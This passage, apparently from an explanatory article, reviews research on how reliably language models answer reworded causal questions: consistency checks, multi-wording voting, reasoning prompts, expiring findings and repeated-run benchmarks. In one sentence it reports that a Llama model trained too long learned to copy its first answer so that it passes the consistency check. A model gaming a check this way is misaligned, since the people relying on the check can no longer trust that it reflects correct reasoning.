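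$$\text{DCC}(Q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat Y = \hat Y' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the two answers differ, the model tries again until they match. This took 3.97 attempts on average. Each attempt contains three answers, so the model gave about 12 answers per question instead of one. Lin and colleagues also used the check as a reward in further training.

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On school mathematics problems with an added condition that changes the reasoning, both uses of the check improved accuracy substantially compared with asking the model directly or showing it two worked examples. Using the check for training worked slightly better than using it for resampling. The paper shows these gains in charts, without giving the figures.

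Other results were mixed. When the added text was irrelevant, the Llama and Phi models improved but the Qwen models did not, apparently because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual way of reasoning. Removing the examples solved the problem. On altered programming problems, the check helped the Llama models and hurt some of the others. On the original school problems, it had little or no benefit beyond that of the worked examples alone.

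The comparison also gives the check an advantage, because the check used about 12 answers per question while the other methods produced one. A majority vote over 12 ordinary answers would have shown how much of the gain came from the check rather than the extra attempts.

A bigger weakness is that nothing checks the middle answer. Lin and colleagues argue that the third answer depends on the second being right, but the third question restores the original facts, so a model can answer it without using the second answer. A model that ignored every change to the bakery problem would answer 7, 7 and 7, and pass. A model could also copy its first answer, because it writes all three steps in one response. The researchers saw this when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for longer than they recommend. They suggest running the steps separately where copying is a concern, though this takes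 more compute.

None of their problems was a reworded causal question, and changing such a question and then changing it back would miss the position heuristic. A model that relies only on order of mention could answer yes to "Did the loose cable cause the fire?", no to "Did the fire cause the loose cable?" and yes again when the first question returns, so its first and third answers would match. Putting the last question in the passive, as "Was the fire caused by the loose cable?", would expose the heuristic because the model would answer no.

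Lin and colleagues describe an earlier method by Kim and Hwang that comes closer to this. It flips "before" to "after" in questions about when events happened, then requires the answers to be consistent with each other. The method notably reduced contradictions about the order of events.

### Asking in several wordings and both directions

A user or a program can apply the same idea without retraining the model, by asking a causal question in different ways and combining the answers. The earlier imaginary model with a weak preference for naming the true cause first shows how this works:

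| Question | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the loose cable cause the fire? | 2.4 | yes |
| Was the fire caused by the loose cable? | 1.6 | yes |
| Did the fire cause the loose cable? | −0.3 | no |
| Was the loose cable caused by the fire? | 0.5 | yes |

The first two margins average 2.0 and the last two average 0.1. Within each pair, order raises one margin by 0.4 and lowers the other by 0.4, so averaging cancels its effect. Averaging works equally well if the difficulty is with passives rather than order, so it can be used without knowing which explanation is right.

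However, an average of 0.1 is still a yes, so the model still answers that the fire caused the loose cable. The average still reflects the model's bias towards yes and its association between cables and fires. These raise the averages for both causal directions by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes them. The difference of 1.9 clearly favours the cable as the cause.

The subtraction shows which direction the model rates as more plausible, but not whether either is true. The two averages should be about equal for the loose cable and last week's rain, where neither causes the other, but they could also be about equal for melting ice and warming, where each causes the other. A small difference is therefore a reason to abstain or investigate further.

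Many commercial models don't provide margins, so a program would see only the answers, which are yes and yes for the cable causing the fire, and no and yes for the reverse. A cautious program would accept that the cable caused the fire and report that the answers about the reverse conflict. This takes four calls to the model instead of one. Testing $W$ wordings in each of two directions, with $K$ runs of each, takes $2WK$ calls, so five wordings run three times take 30.

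How much those calls improve accuracy depends on whether the errors are shared across wordings. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time in any single wording, and all the wordings ask about the same direction. The errors might be independent across wordings. Alternatively, half of them might be shared, so that the model gets 5% of the questions wrong in every wording and its remaining errors are independent.

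| Method | Calls | Independent errors: answered | Independent errors: right when answered | Half shared: answered | Half shared: right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 1 | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Two wordings, abstain if they differ | 2 | 82.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Five wordings, majority answer | 5 | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 94.9% |
| Five wordings, abstain unless all agree | 5 | 59.0% | over 99.9% | 77.5% | 93.5% |

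Asking again in new words works extremely well when errors are independent, but when wordings share errors, the majority answer can never be right more than 95% of the time, however many wordings a program tries. If the program answers only when all wordings agree, adding wordings even lowers accuracy among the answered questions, from 94.2% with two wordings to 93.5% with five, because each new wording disqualifies some correct answers while the shared errors remain unanimous.

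Stomach ulcers are a plausible example. People long blamed them on spicy food, though most come from a bacterium or certain painkillers. A model that had learned the old belief would answer yes to "spicy food causes ulcers" and "ulcers are caused by spicy food", and no to both reversed claims. Its four answers would show the same pattern as those of a model that had learned the correct direction, even though it would be wrong about what causes ulcers.

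Real models seem to repeat many of their errors when asked the same question again. In the audit by Paruchuri and colleagues, accuracy barely rose when answers were withheld on questions where two replies differed. Rewording the question should expose more errors, but it can't expose one that the model repeats under every wording.

### Reasoning before answering

Another remedy is to make the model reason step by step, which takes only one call, though a longer one. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models with and without such reasoning. They used questions that psychologists had earlier given to 48 undergraduates. Each question, set in economics, weather or society, describes a collider, in which two independent causes can produce the same effect, and the answer is a probability from 0 to 100.

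The researchers replaced meaningful names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" in some prompts, so that stored knowledge couldn't help, and added irrelevant sentences to some. Combining these two changes with the two ways of answering gave eight conditions.

The questions don't state how common the causes are or how strongly they act, so no particular number is correct. But certain patterns are. Suppose rain and a sprinkler can each wet a lawn. If the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler is a likely cause. If it has rained, the sprinkler becomes less likely, because the rain already accounts for the wet grass. Psychologists call this explaining away, and Dettki and colleagues measured it as

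$$\text{EA} = P(\text{sprinkler} \mid \text{wet, no rain}) - P(\text{sprinkler} \mid \text{wet, rain})$$

EA is 0.5 if each cause is present half the time and the lawn is wet exactly when at least one is present. Given a wet lawn, the sprinkler is then certain to be on if the other cause is absent and 50% likely to be on if it is present. The undergraduates averaged only about 0.1. They also tended to think one cause made the other more likely even when they knew nothing about the effect, although the causes were independent.

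Most models didn't share these biases. They explained away more strongly than people did and treated the causes as independent. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model from 2025, answered nearly the same way in all eight conditions. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied much more when it answered directly, but reasoning made it considerably steadier. Smaller and older models were generally the most sensitive.

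A second measurement offers a possible reason for this steadiness. The researchers fitted each model's answers to a formula for the probability of the effect:

$$P(E \mid C_1, C_2) = 1 - (1-b)(1-m_1)^{C_1}(1-m_2)^{C_2}$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the strengths of the causes, and $b$ is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers implied strengths near 1 and a $b$ near 0, as if the stated causes always worked and no others existed. People allowed more for other causes. A model that applies a stated rule this literally should be less likely to change its answer when the names change, but it could be overconfident about real situations with unmentioned causes, such as dew wetting a lawn.

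Dettki and colleagues changed names and added distractions, but they didn't compare active with passive questions or vary which event a sentence named first. Their results show that strong models can cope with some changes that shouldn't matter, though not whether the same models cope with changes in which event is mentioned first.

### Old findings tested on new models

Many early findings about language models no longer hold. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over the models' release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect was left.

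| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Five of the nine findings about reasoning no longer held. Neither did the finding that models overlook facts in the middle of a long text, which is also an effect of position. The reversal curse had weakened but not disappeared, which is consistent with the Google study of stored facts.

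These verdicts describe a trend across models. Queen and Zou note that a finding can count as expired even when the effect is still strong in some individual models, so someone using a small or older model can't rely on the average. The findings on the reversal curse and the trouble with long texts also don't come from tests of reworded causal questions.

Most of the effects shrank substantially within 15 months of publication, which is a problem for a field that tests old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. Those from 2026 tested models with a median age of 531 days (about 17 months), and 69% tested models at least a year old. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about Queen and Zou's work, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

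### Being right once and being right every time

The newest models can score well on a single attempt and still answer unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image.

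The researchers ran each question six times. Besides ordinary accuracy, they estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four runs each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. If $c_j$ is the number of correct runs out of six on question $j$, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}$$

with the division applied to each of the four factors. This is a harsh standard. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 runs gets 5/15 for that question and 1 for each of the others, so its score for the family is only 33%.

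| Model | One attempt | One question, four runs | Whole family, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt and averaged 86% on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied from run to run. Most of its failures were on questions it got wrong every time, so asking them again would not have revealed a problem.

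Models that failed one question often answered close variants of it correctly. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. If errors on reworded causal questions were as weakly related, combining a model's answers to several wordings would remove most of the errors.

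That reading would be generous, because the variants are not paraphrases. One family asks for the color of every word's second letter in one image and its third letter in another, so the correct answers differ and can't be combined by voting. Some variants may also be harder than others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few mistakes. Because models can share failures like this, asking a second company's model is not always an independent check.

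The failure rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on question families without images. People averaged 90.8%, but they answered only one question per family, without the variants or repeated runs.

More reasoning helped some models much more than others. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on whole families rose from 74.3% at its low reasoning setting to 92.4% at its highest, while Gemini 4 Neon's barely changed. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain on causal and counterfactual questions was 18.3 percentage points, but this is very weak evidence because the category has only two families (eight questions).

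None of these studies asked the models of late 2026 the same causal question in both the active and the passive voice. The climate experiment tested both voices, but on models from 2025 or earlier. Repeating it on all 276 original pairs, with six runs each of the four usual questions and two "result from" questions, would take 9,936 short calls per model, about three times as many as Kelly and colleagues made.
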